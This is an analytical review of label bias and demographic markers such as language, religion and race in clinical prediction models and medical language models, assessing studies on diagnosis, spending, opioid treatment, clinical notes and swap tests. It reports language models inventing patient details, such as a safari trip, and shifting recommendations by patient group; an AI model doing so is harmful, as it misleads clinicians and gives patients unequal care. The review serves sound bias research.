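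Label errors are much less of a problem when they are unrelated to the inputs than when they vary with the marker. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that if the label equals the true outcome plus independent noise, extra information still helps or at least does no harm. When the errors do vary with the marker, whether including it does harm depends on how the marker relates to the true outcome, which nobody recorded. The researchers suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample of people, or checking whether the choice of inputs remains sound under a range of assumptions.

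### Missed diagnoses and treatment decisions

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that about 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed. Missed diagnoses would make a model's predictions too low for everyone. They become label bias when doctors miss more cases in one group, which could easily happen with conditions such as depression that doctors diagnose mainly by talking to the patient.

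A label can also record a treatment decision. Suppose a developer uses blood transfusion as the label for serious bleeding. A model with access to the religion field would predict almost no serious bleeding among Jehovah's Witnesses, who generally refuse transfusions. A model without that field would be far more accurate for them. This error can occur even when doctors treat everyone fairly and the transfusion records are correct.

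*English versus Non-English Language Preference and Computed Tomography Use* (Nelson, Sheff and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on language. The study covered 1,167 children aged 2 to 14 with minor head injuries at one emergency department in Indianapolis. A standard rule sorts such children by their risk of a serious brain injury and lets doctors choose between a CT scan and observation for those at intermediate risk. Among the 430 children at intermediate risk, doctors scanned 156 of the 346 whose recorded language preference was English (45%) and 24 of the other 84 (29%). After adjustment for age, headache and visible signs of severity such as vomiting, the odds of a scan were about half as high in the non-English group (odds ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.92). Race had no clear association with scanning after the same adjustment, and adding it to the analysis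 didn't change the result for language.

In the full cohort, the difference by language was smaller and could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.78, 0.50 to 1.22). Nelson and colleagues suspect that communication explains the pattern, since decisions about intermediate-risk children depend partly on what parents report and prefer. They couldn't test this because they had no data on interpreter use or on which languages the families spoke.

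A model trained to imitate these doctors would recommend fewer scans for children whose families prefer another language, even when the injuries look the same. It isn't clear that fewer scans would harm them. Among the intermediate-risk children, the hospital admitted none of the 84 in the non-English group and 8 of the 346 in the English group. One child in the non-English group and two in the English group came back and were newly diagnosed with a brain injury. Scans found injuries about as often in both groups.

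These numbers are far too small to show that fewer scans were safe. One case among 84 children is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 6%, and the scans doctors ordered can't reveal injuries in children they didn't scan. But CT also exposes children to radiation, so perhaps the doctors scanned too many English speakers. *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records* (Perets, Stagno and colleagues, 2024) excluded 45 papers from its review because they showed a difference between groups without showing that bias caused it. Similarly, a developer here knows that this label differs by language, but not which group got the better care.

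The same data could also produce a detection problem. If the label were "brain injury found on CT", an injury would count only if a doctor ordered a scan. At scanning rates of 29% and 45%, if scans found injuries equally often in both groups, the recorded injury rate would be more than a third lower in the non-English group, whatever the true rates. Doctors' notes can also pass on such patterns.

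### Spending as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of label bias concerns race. Hospitals and insurers in the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that offer extra nursing and primary care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score was a prediction of health care costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, put the average difference in spending at $1,801 a year.

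Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Among those classified as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. The algorithm automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

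MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the study list the algorithm's inputs as age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, with no mention of race. So a model can reproduce unequal spending even when race is not one of its inputs.

Changing the label to include the number of chronic illnesses reduced the bias by 84%, according to NIHCM, a foundation that funded the research. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study, measured how readily a model can learn from each group's data. High-risk Black and White patients differed clearly on this measure when the label was total cost, but not when it was the number of active chronic conditions. However, illness counts come from diagnoses, so if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the improved label still understates their need.

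Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied what a developer can do when cost is the only label available. Using a synthetic version of the same data, they trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs, including race, sex, age and past spending, and another from only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. This is good evidence against using every available input. It provides little evidence about race in particular, because the smaller model dropped 22 inputs at once and past spending may have mattered more.

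Spending could mislead in the same way for patients who face a language barrier and avoid appointments. The direction of the error is uncertain, though, because people who skip early care sometimes need expensive emergency treatment later.

### False alarms in opioid treatment

Removing race had a visible effect in a study of treatment for opioid addiction. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used records of 366,825 courses of outpatient medication treatment that ended between 2015 and 2019 to develop models that predict whether treatment will end early. Clinics could use these predictions to decide who gets reminders, counseling or help with transportation.

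| Predicting premature discontinuation | AUROC | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with race | 0.656 | 35% | 65% |
| Logistic regression without race | 0.655 | 39% | 56% |
| Boosted decision trees with race | 0.689 | 30% | 57% |
| Boosted decision trees without race | 0.688 | 32% | 47% |

Dropping race hardly changed AUROC, but in the logistic regression it reduced the gap in false positive rates from 30 points to 17. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models overestimated Black patients' likelihood of dropout and may have used race as a shortcut.

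The usual reply is that unequal error rates can reflect unequal base rates, meaning that the outcome is more common in one group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains the standard proof of a closely related point. If a score is calibrated within each group, the average scores can't match across groups both for people with the outcome and for people without it, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

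In the opioid data, 60% of Black patients and 53% of White patients discontinued prematurely. That 7-point difference explains the 30-point gap in false positives, though it looks too small to do so. Based on the published error rates, the logistic regression with race flagged about 75% of Black patients and 47% of White patients. Among flagged patients, 66% of Black patients and 65% of White patients dropped out, and among unflagged patients, 44% and 43% did. A flag therefore indicated almost the same risk of dropout in both groups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model overestimated dropout among Black patients.

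The gap in the share of patients flagged is large because the model is weak. Flagged patients dropped out only about 22 percentage points more often than unflagged ones. If flagged patients drop out at the same rate in both groups, and unflagged patients do too, a 7-point difference in dropout requires a difference of about 7/0.22, or 32 points, in the share flagged. The boosted trees give nearly the same result.

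The reply depends on the recorded base rates being accurate, and there are reasons to doubt them. The dropout label covers patients who left for unknown reasons, stopped coming or lost their place after a long absence. Patients who were expelled for breaking rules, went to jail or died count as negatives, as do those who completed treatment. If clinics recorded about 4,100 of the 57,814 Black patients' discharges as dropouts but would have recorded similar discharges of White patients as something else, that would explain the whole difference in base rates. Nobody has shown that clinics did this, but it would strongly affect the predictions.

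The study's other outcome gives further reason to doubt that the dropout label simply measures engagement. Black patients had more recorded dropouts, but about 43% of them stayed in treatment for more than 180 days, compared with 38% of White patients. A developer who used this second outcome as the label would conclude that Black patients were the more engaged group.

A model can learn historical bias even when every label is correct. Black patients may drop out more often because they have fewer clinics nearby or less reliable transportation. If so, and if flagged patients are offered help, removing race would make the model worse at finding patients who need it. The logistic regression with race missed 18% of Black patients who dropped out and 43% of White patients who did. Wang and colleagues don't report these rates for the models without race, so the ablation shows how many false alarms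 Black patients avoided but not how many correct flags they lost.

Leaving out a marker doesn't reliably lower the highest error rate. When the team removed age from the logistic regression, the false positive rate for patients over 55 rose from 49% to 57%. Removing Hispanic ethnicity lowered the rate for Hispanic patients from 56% to 47%. The study's inputs didn't include language or religion, and Hispanic ethnicity was the closest to language. In data from 2020 to 2023, the logistic regression's AUROC was 0.72 and the larger of its two error gaps between Black and White patients had shrunk from 30 points to 16, so the exact figures can change over time.

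### Correcting the labels

A developer who knows the detection rates can correct for them by division. In the invented hospital, 18%/0.9 and 12%/0.6 both give the true risk of 20%. But a developer who wrongly assumes that staff detect 75% of cases in the second group gets 16%, and one who assumes 50% gets 24%. The correction is accurate only if the assumed rate is accurate, and that rate must come from a source other than the labels.

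Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues look for undertesting in the history of tests and in how advanced the disease is at diagnosis. If one group's diseases tend to be further along when doctors find them, doctors may be testing that group too little. The researchers use a hidden Markov model, which estimates a sequence of unobserved states from patients' records. The hidden states are no disease, early disease and late disease. In each period, a patient can move to the next stage and may or may not get a test. The chance of a test in the earlier stages depends on the group.

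After fitting this model, they estimate the chance that each undiagnosed patient in the under-tested group would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested that patient as often as a well-monitored reference group. They use these estimates to fill in some of the missing diagnoses, then train an ordinary prediction model on the revised labels. The marker can remain an input. The method is meant to preserve the marker's link with the disease while removing its effect on testing.

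In simulations with 50,000 patients, a fifth of them in an under-tested group, that group had 1.34 times as many cases as the usual marker-aware model predicted. Leaving out the marker barely helped, with a ratio of 1.30, while the corrected model's ratio was 1.01. The marker-blind model did much worse than in the invented hospital because the under-tested group's true risk was also about 28% higher. Under-testing hid about a quarter of the group's cases, so the two effects nearly canceled out in the records (1.28 × 0.75 ≈ 0.96), and including the marker changed the predictions little.

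The method rests on some strong assumptions:

- The disease only gets worse, at the same speed in every group.
- Tests are always right.
- Testing rates stay constant over time for a given group and stage.
- Patients with late disease are equally likely to get a test whatever their group.

The team deliberately violated two of these assumptions. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio in the under-tested group rose to 1.20, still better than in the uncorrected models. When the disease progressed faster in that group, the method counted some of the faster progression as missed testing and overcorrected, giving a ratio of 0.90.

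They also applied the method to chronic kidney disease, using 123,460 people from UK Biobank, a large British research database. Diabetes raised the odds of a urine test about tenfold. Women had lower odds of a test than men (odds ratio 0.69), while people who weren't White had higher odds than White people (1.49), so a developer who assumed that minority patients always get fewer tests would have corrected in the wrong direction. Among people without diabetes, the ratio of cases to predictions fell from 1.55 to 1.01. The team measured this against outcomes that the hidden Markov model had filled in, so it shows that the final model fits the corrected labels but doesn't show that those labels are true. Testing a random sample of undiagnosed people would give much better evidence.

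This study did not cover language or religion. The approach could work for language if the record holds test dates, disease stage and a reliable preferred-language field. I would worry less about the assumption about late disease for kidney failure, which routine blood tests can reveal, than for a condition that doctors find by asking about symptoms, because a language barrier could delay diagnosis at every stage. The method can't be used for the children with head injuries, since it needs a disease that progresses slowly enough for a late diagnosis to show that doctors missed it earlier.

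## Language and religion in clinical notes and in the models that read them

Nurses write in their notes that a patient keeps kosher, wants her Bible within reach or needs a Russian interpreter, because the next shift has to know. The best evidence on what a model can infer from such words comes from a study of race, in which religion and language were among the strongest clues.

### "Baptist", "kosher" and "Russian"

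Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether a model could tell Black patients from White patients by their nursing notes. They used notes from 28,032 patients in Boston, from the MIMIC data, and 29,807 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. They left out other groups, which were smaller.

To find words that name a race, the team fitted a simple model to the full notes and read through the words it relied on most. Before training, they deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". In New York, they also deleted area codes and the names of neighborhoods and hospitals that indicated race. They did not remove words about religion or language.

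The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUROC stayed above 0.7 in every subgroup the team checked, including people with diabetes and newborns in intensive care.

One of the models gives each word a weight toward Black or White. In New York, "Baptist" had the largest weight toward Black, ahead of "sickle" (as in sickle cell disease) and "hypertension", and "bible" was also in the top ten. "Russian" had the largest weight toward White, with "kosher" third and "hebrew" sixth. In Boston, "Russian" had the third-largest weight toward White, and no religious word was in either top ten.

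Adam and colleagues predicted only race, so their results don't show how well a model could predict religion or language from notes. The word "kosher" or "interpreter" in a patient's notes would make the prediction easy. But most notes probably never mention religion, so a model could identify it for only a few patients, whereas a language barrier comes up whenever a nurse has to explain something. A word like "kosher" also records a practice rather than the affiliation in the religion column.

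Single words can also mislead human readers. "Mongolian" had by far the largest weight toward Black patients in Boston. In these notes it almost certainly refers to a birthmark common in darker-skinned babies, since the data included newborns, but a reader could mistake it for a nationality or a language.

Deleting more words only partly hid patients' race. When the team removed common skin-related words from the Boston notes, AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.76. When they removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, it was still 0.73. The remaining signal comes from small differences in how often many words are used. Among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. Deleting every word for a religion or a language would leave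 these differences in place.

### Can doctors see it?

Adam and colleagues also showed ten of the Boston notes to 42 physicians and asked them to guess each patient's race. The physicians were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and said that about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses. The team concluded that doctors overseeing a model could not tell whether it was relying on race.

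The comparison favors the model. The researchers chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model itself would have scored about 50% on them. The best model also had everything the nurses had written about a patient, while the physicians had one note per patient. The physicians' lack of confidence suggests that race isn't obvious from a redacted note, but the study doesn't show that a model can detect signs of race that physicians can't when both have the same text.

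A doctor would probably recognize a patient's religion or language in clinical notes more easily than less explicit group markers, because a plain word often reveals them. The model's use of that word would be harder to notice. For example, "interpreter" could contribute to a risk score for a good reason or a bad one.

### Copying a treatment gap from redacted notes

Guessing a patient's race does no harm by itself, so Adam and colleagues ran a simulation to see what could follow from it. They used the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults in Boston but invented the conditions and treatment decisions. They randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain, and had simulated doctors treat a smaller share of the Black patients who had it than of the White patients. In the mildest version, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible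 Black patients received the treatment. The team then trained a model to predict treatment from the condition and the notes, with the race words removed.

A 10-point gap in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10.

Because the condition and the treatment were invented, the notes had no real connection with either, except through race. A word like "Russian" could still have received a small positive weight, because eligible patients with that word in their notes were more often White and so more likely to receive the treatment. The model reproduced only about a third of the gap, presumably because it could infer race only roughly. It was also trained on few patients, and might have reproduced more of the gap if there had been more of them.

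The same thing could happen with language, and probably more easily. Doctors in the Indianapolis emergency department ordered fewer CT scans for intermediate-risk children whose families preferred a language other than English. A model trained on notes from that department could learn this difference from the word "interpreter", even without a language column. For religion, the effect would depend on how often the notes mention it. Real notes also contain good reasons for treating or not treating someone, so a model could copy a larger or smaller share of a gap in practice than in the simulation.

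### Errors by patient language

In *Hurtful Words* (2020), Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared a note-reading model's errors by patient language, which few studies have done. They trained a version of BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers for other programs to use, on the MIMIC-III notes. They combined its output with age and severity scores to predict death in the hospital and various diagnoses, 57 tasks in total. They then compared the errors for English speakers, about 84% of patients, with those for speakers of other languages.

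With 57 tasks, chance alone would produce about three significant gaps at the usual 5% level, so the team also corrected for multiple testing.

| Measure | Tasks with a gap | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 17 (higher for other languages in 15) | 14 (higher for other languages in all) |
| False negative rate | 7 (lower for other languages in 5) | 1 (lower for English) |
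| False positive rate | 9 (lower for English in 8) | 3 (lower for English in all) |

Zhang and colleagues list language in their abstract among the attributes for which the gaps often favored the majority group, which is true of false positives. For missed diagnoses, which they consider the more important error, most of the gaps favored patients who spoke other languages, and only one gap in either direction survived the correction. The solid finding, in the first row of the table, is that the model flagged speakers of other languages more often.

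Whether that is a fault depends on how ill these patients were. If they had more of the diagnoses, a good model should flag them more often. The labels were billing codes, so if doctors had missed more illness in these patients than in others (label bias again), some of the apparent false alarms would have been correct.

In the same data, the model flagged Hispanic patients less often than other groups in 18 tasks, although it flagged speakers of other languages more often than English speakers. It also missed more of Hispanic patients' diagnoses in seven tasks, and all seven gaps remained after the correction, so if anything it flagged them too rarely. One likely reason for the difference between the ethnicity and language results is that many of the hospital's non-English speakers weren't Hispanic, since the word "Russian" was an indicator that a patient was White in these records. Using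 the Hispanic results as a stand-in for language would have given the wrong direction for the difference in flagging.

### Race in the vital signs

A model can infer group membership without reading text. Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2017), in *RIDDLE*, found that a patient's disease history helps predict race and ethnicity. They suggested that differences in occupation, preventive care, lifestyle and genes could explain this link.

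Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, gave their models only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from intensive care patients in American hospitals. They matched patients from different groups by age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness to rule out simpler explanations. The models distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.74, Hispanic from Black patients with 0.74, and Hispanic from White patients with 0.67.

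Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin color affects its readings. The AUROC for distinguishing Black from White patients was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, and it fell to 0.60 when oxygen measured through an arterial line replaced the oximeter readings. Blood pressure was somewhat predictive whether staff measured it with a cuff (0.64) or an arterial line (0.63), and the frequency of measurements was only slightly predictive (0.57).

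Velichkovska and colleagues say that their finding held in patients with other illnesses, but it did not hold in those with heart failure, where their tuned model scored 0.50. The matching also left some differences between the groups, including a median age of 59 for Black patients and 63 for White patients. However, a smaller sample with exactly matched ages gave an even higher AUROC of 0.78.

The study didn't test language or religion, and its result probably doesn't apply well to them. Oximeter readings can help reveal that a patient speaks Haitian Creole or belongs to a mostly Black church, but only because both are linked to skin color. They couldn't help distinguish Catholics from Protestants of the same race. Still, a hospital can't assume that a model given only vital signs is unable to infer race.

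### Associations from outside the hospital

A model trained from scratch on one hospital's records can learn only what is in them. Language models usually learn first from a very large amount of other text, and they retain associations from that text when hospitals use them.

Zhang and colleagues found an example in SciBERT, the model they started from, which had been trained on scientific papers but not yet on any notes from the Boston hospital. They gave it a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and left a blank for where staff sent the patient. The model filled in "hospital" when the sentence described the patient as White or Caucasian, and "prison" when it described the patient as Black, African or African American.

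Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, investigated how much of this kind of bias comes from the notes. ClinicalBERT is another model trained on the MIMIC notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from them, varied the patient's race and gender, and measured the probability the model gave to words such as "refused" and "agreed". Of 32 statistically significant shifts in probability, 21 went in the opposite direction to the pattern in the notes. For instance, "refused" is about twice as common in the notes of Black patients as in those of White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

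Soetan's conclusion that the model generates most of the bias itself is too strong. If the notes had no influence on the direction of the shifts, 21 or more contradictions out of 32 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Versions of BERT trained on hospital notes were first trained on other text, and the shifts could easily come from that text. The study varied race and gender, not language or religion.

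Chatbots can visibly add such associations to the text they write. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, made up details when it wrote medical reports, such as a safari trip to South Africa for Black male patients. Of 200 patient reports, 16 showed bias in how the model restated the patient's information. A false travel history could matter because doctors use travel to decide which infections to look for.

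### The swap test

Researchers usually look for these associations with a swap test, in which they write a case, change only the marker, and compare the model's answers. A careful test includes a version with no marker and repeats each question, because a language model can answer the same question differently. It should also include copies with an irrelevant phrase added, since any change in wording can shift an answer.

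The answer should change with the marker if the marker is relevant to the question, and should otherwise stay the same. These invented cases illustrate both situations.

| Case | Marker swapped | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wrist | Christian to Hindu | Nothing | Everything |
| Chest pain | Prefers English to prefers Vietnamese | An interpreter | Urgency, tests, treatment |
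| Bleeding ulcer | Catholic to Jehovah's Witness | A question about which blood products the patient accepts, and a plan for refusal | Diagnosis and urgency |
| Diabetes treated with insulin, just before Ramadan | Christian to Muslim | A question about fasting, and perhaps the doses | Diagnosis |

Someone with clinical knowledge has to write down the expected answer for each version of a case before the test. If testers only counted changed answers, the best score would go to a model that gave the Jehovah's Witness and the Catholic the same advice, even when their advice should differ. Scoring the parts of an answer separately also helps, because a model might correctly call an interpreter for a patient with chest pain but make the serious error of skipping the heart tracing.

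For questions about probability, the size of the change also matters. For example, when a case mentions Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry, a model's estimate of the chance of a harmful BRCA variant should rise from a fraction of a percent to about 2.5%. It would be wrong to leave the estimate unchanged or to raise it to 30%.

Swap tests are also limited because they change only the marker, not the other clues that accompany it in a real record. A model could treat "Muslim" and "Christian" identically and still respond to "halal" in a diet order.

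### Language and religion in a drug-safety test

In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) ran one of the few swap tests that include both language and religion. They took 1,000 reports about cancer patients from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events, which covers harm reported after taking a drug. They gave two language models each patient's age, sex, weight, drug and disease, and asked whether a particular event would happen. Each case came with one of 25 personas, such as "an Arabic-speaking person" or "a renter". The models had to answer as a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient.

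The table shows how often each model answered yes. The ranges cover the three roles.

| Persona | ChatGPT-4o | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic-speaking | 69–80% | 60–62% |
| Spanish-speaking | 69–81% | 58–62% |
| English-speaking | 67–77% | 37–41% |
| Jewish | 70–78% | 60–65% |
| Christian | 69–77% | 57–64% |
| Atheist | 68–82% | 55–59% |
| "Religious" | 55–56% | 53–61% |

Liu and colleagues misleadingly call these figures accuracy. Every case came from a report of an event that had happened, so the right answer was always yes, and a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. They present it as striking that predictions were sometimes more accurate for disadvantaged personas, such as homeless people, than for privileged ones. This means only that the models predicted harm for them more often. The data contain no patients who stayed well, so they can't show whether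 the models would have predicted harm for those patients too.

The other big problem is that the prompt gave "yes" as the answer without any information about the persona, then told the model to incorporate the persona and re-evaluate "strictly based on the updated context". A model that changed its answer was arguably just following instructions, so the results provide little evidence of how often a patient's language would affect either model's predictions without such instructions.

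Comparing personas is still useful because they all came with the same instructions. The smaller model, Bio-Medical-Llama, predicted harm 17 to 25 percentage points more often for Arabic or Spanish speakers than for English speakers. Each figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the difference isn't noise. For ChatGPT-4o, the gap was under 5 points. Some of the models' written explanations explicitly gave language as a reason. One was "Lower risk in English-speaking patients", and another referred to unnamed studies showing more abdominal pain in Arabic speakers.

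A language barrier could raise the risk of harm from a drug, for example if a patient misunderstands the dose. That might justify a small difference for some events, but not a gap of around 20 points across a mixed set of side effects.

Religion made less difference. For each model and role, the figures for the Jewish, Christian and atheist personas were within 6 points of each other. The exception was the "Religious" persona, for which ChatGPT-4o answered yes 13 to 21 points less often than for "Christian". Christians are religious, so the wording of the label is a more likely cause than a belief about religion and side effects. ChatGPT-4o mentioned the persona in about half of its explanations for "Religious" and in fewer than a fifth for "Christian", so it may have treated the vaguer label as a sign that the persona should affect the answer.

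A marker can change a model's answers even when the averages with and without it are similar. If adding "Jewish" to a set of notes changed 50 answers from yes to no and another 50 from no to yes, the average would stay the same. Comparing the answers case by case would reveal these changes.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

In April 2025, a team led by Mahmud Omar, with researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, published a much larger swap test. They ran nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions with identical clinical details but different social or demographic labels, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* lists race, gender, sexuality, income and housing status as examples of the labels, but not language or religion. The team collected over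 1.7 million answers, all based on the same 1,000 cases.

All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Recommendations for a mental health assessment were six to seven times as common for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. All nine also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the team compared the models' answers with physicians' decisions and with each model's own answer to the same case without a group label.

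The difference in scans is the clearest error. A patient's income doesn't change which scan would find the problem, although a model could easily have learned the association because richer patients do get more scans. Housing is less simple, because a doctor may have good reason to keep a homeless patient in the hospital overnight if the alternative is recovering on the street, but that reason wouldn't explain an invasive procedure.

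Since nine models agreed, the cause is probably something they share, such as similar training text. That text presumably also contains many associations with religions and languages, so these markers could plausibly shift the answers too, but Omar's results don't show in which direction or by how much.

Research from other countries might help, because the groups differ. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three popular Chinese models and found that their answers varied with the patient's sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. When asked to write teaching cases, Baichuan was more likely than the other two to underrepresent ethnic minorities. Some of China's minorities differ from the Han majority in religion or language, so ethnicity is a closer, though still indirect, proxy for those markers there than race is in the United States. *Evaluating and addressing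 demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, found that gender and racial or ethnic bias were particularly common in this literature.

### Tests of newer models

One simple remedy is to prompt the model to be fair. UCSF reports that in Omar's study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o. A later experiment found that prompts about equity had an unwelcome side effect.

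In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) gave 47 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, medical exam questions with and without an added sentence about equity. This is close to a swap test in reverse, because the model supplies the marker instead of the researcher. Without the sentence, 0.7% of answers added a demographic detail that wasn't in the question. With it, 33.1% did, and the rate rose in every model. A sentence of similar length about avoiding diagnostic errors had almost no such effect, so the cause was the topic rather than the extra words.

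Most of the additions were harmless remarks about the general population, and overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. But in 2.4% of the answers, the added detail changed the model's choice, nearly always to a wrong one. One question described a woman with a painless neck swelling and didn't mention her race. With the equity sentence added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred to disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women" and switched from the right thyroid disease to a wrong one.

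Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the sentence. The additions were mostly about race, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and Mardian and Liu give no figures for religion or language. They suspect that any instruction with strong associations would have a similar effect. If so, a hospital's instruction to "consider cultural and religious needs" might lead a model to add religious needs that the patient doesn't have, which would be easy to test.

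The way a patient talks can also act as a marker. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices. The clinical voice sounded like a clinician, the socioeconomic voice like a patient with money and work problems, and the cultural voice like a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. None of the retellings was supposed to name a group. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on questions about the clinical retellings, 54.6% on the socioeconomic ones and 53.1% on the cultural ones.

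One case involved a man who had a form of dementia but no hallucinations. Eight of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis when given the clinical version. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and eight of 11 models chose a different dementia, one known for visual hallucinations.

These retellings changed more than the voice, so they were not a proper swap test. The cultural versions averaged 301 words and the clinical ones 117. About half of the patient-voiced versions left out the patient's exact age, and most added medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences, and none explained most of the gap in accuracy. In 84 cases the socioeconomic version happened to include the whole original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. The model that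 wrote the retellings also ran with a more random setting for the two patient voices, and the team couldn't rule this out as a cause.

For language, a patient's phrasing may be a more realistic danger than the word "Arabic-speaking" in a prompt. A patient who describes chest pain in a second language, or through a relative, may use phrases not found in textbooks. However, the retellings were all machine-generated and in English, and the three physicians who reviewed a sample found the cultural ones the least realistic. Real interpreted conversations could be easier or harder for a model.

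Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. When the models first rewrote the account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary alone, the gap halved and accuracy for the two patient voices rose by about 4 points. The summaries sometimes contained plausible but invented details, so a clinician would have to check them against what the patient said.

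## Why a marker that predicts well in one hospital can mislead in another

A model is trained on data from one or a few hospitals to learn what a patient's preferred language or religion predicts, and other hospitals may then use it. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or practices in the training data and those at the hospital using the model. A marker's weight can stay accurate despite a lot of distribution shift, as long as the difference in risk between groups stays the same among patients who are alike on every other input.

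Suppose a hospital has no interpreters. Patients who prefer English have a 10% chance of a bad outcome, and otherwise identical patients who prefer another language have a 16.7% chance. A model trained there learns an odds ratio of 1.8 for the second group (odds of 0.2 versus 0.111). A different hospital has interpreters around the clock, and everyone's risk is 10% regardless of language. If the model is used there, it still applies the ratio of 1.8 and predicts a 16.7% risk for patients who prefer another language.

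In the table, we assume that each hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom prefer another language, and that doctors act when a patient's risk reaches 15%.

| | No interpreters (training hospital) | Interpreters (new hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| True risk, prefer another language | 16.7% | 10% |
| Marker-aware prediction for them | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Marker-blind prediction for everyone | 11.3% | 11.3% |
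| Net benefit, marker-aware | 0.004 | −0.012 |
| Net benefit, marker-blind | 0 | 0 |

In the new hospital, the marker-aware model flags all 200 patients who prefer another language, and 180 of the flags are false. Using the marker does about three times as much harm there as it did good in the training hospital. Moving a model in the opposite direction is also dangerous, because a model from the hospital with interpreters would predict a 10% risk for patients whose true risk is 16.7%, and doctors would treat none of them.

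Even a correct weight doesn't guarantee that error rates will transfer. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) give formal conditions under which they do. The gap in false negative rates between groups will stay the same if patients of the same group with the same outcome have the same mix of inputs in both places. If non-English speakers at the new hospital arrive with milder heart failure, more of those who later return would score below the threshold, and the model would miss them even if every risk estimate were right.

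Schrouff and colleagues found that error patterns changed within a single hospital. They trained a model to predict long stays in the general intensive care units of the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data, then tested it in the cardiac units. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was relatively poor in the general units and relatively good in the cardiac units. The gap between men and women grew from 1 percentage point to 2.7. They examined age and sex, but a similar change by language is plausible if some units call interpreters more readily than others.

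### Different patients, different care

In Boston, a preferred language of "Spanish" usually marks a patient who speaks a minority language and may need an interpreter. In Miami, where most people speak Spanish at home, the patient's nurse may well speak it too. In Madrid, almost every patient would have this code, so a model trained in Boston would apply its adjustment to nearly the whole hospital. Recoding the field as "prefers a language other than the hospital's" would fix the problem in Madrid, but in Miami it would still flag Spanish-speaking patients whose nurses speak Spanish.

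A single "non-English" code has a similar problem, since its weight is an average over whichever languages the training hospital's patients speak. In the Boston study of admission notes, most of the non-English group preferred Spanish. In the Toronto audit by Ford and colleagues, the most common languages were Cantonese (27%), Tamil (14%) and Italian (8%). The Washington State Hospital Association compared sepsis deaths for each language with those for English and found broad variation, but some of it is probably chance because the comparison included languages with as few as ten claims.

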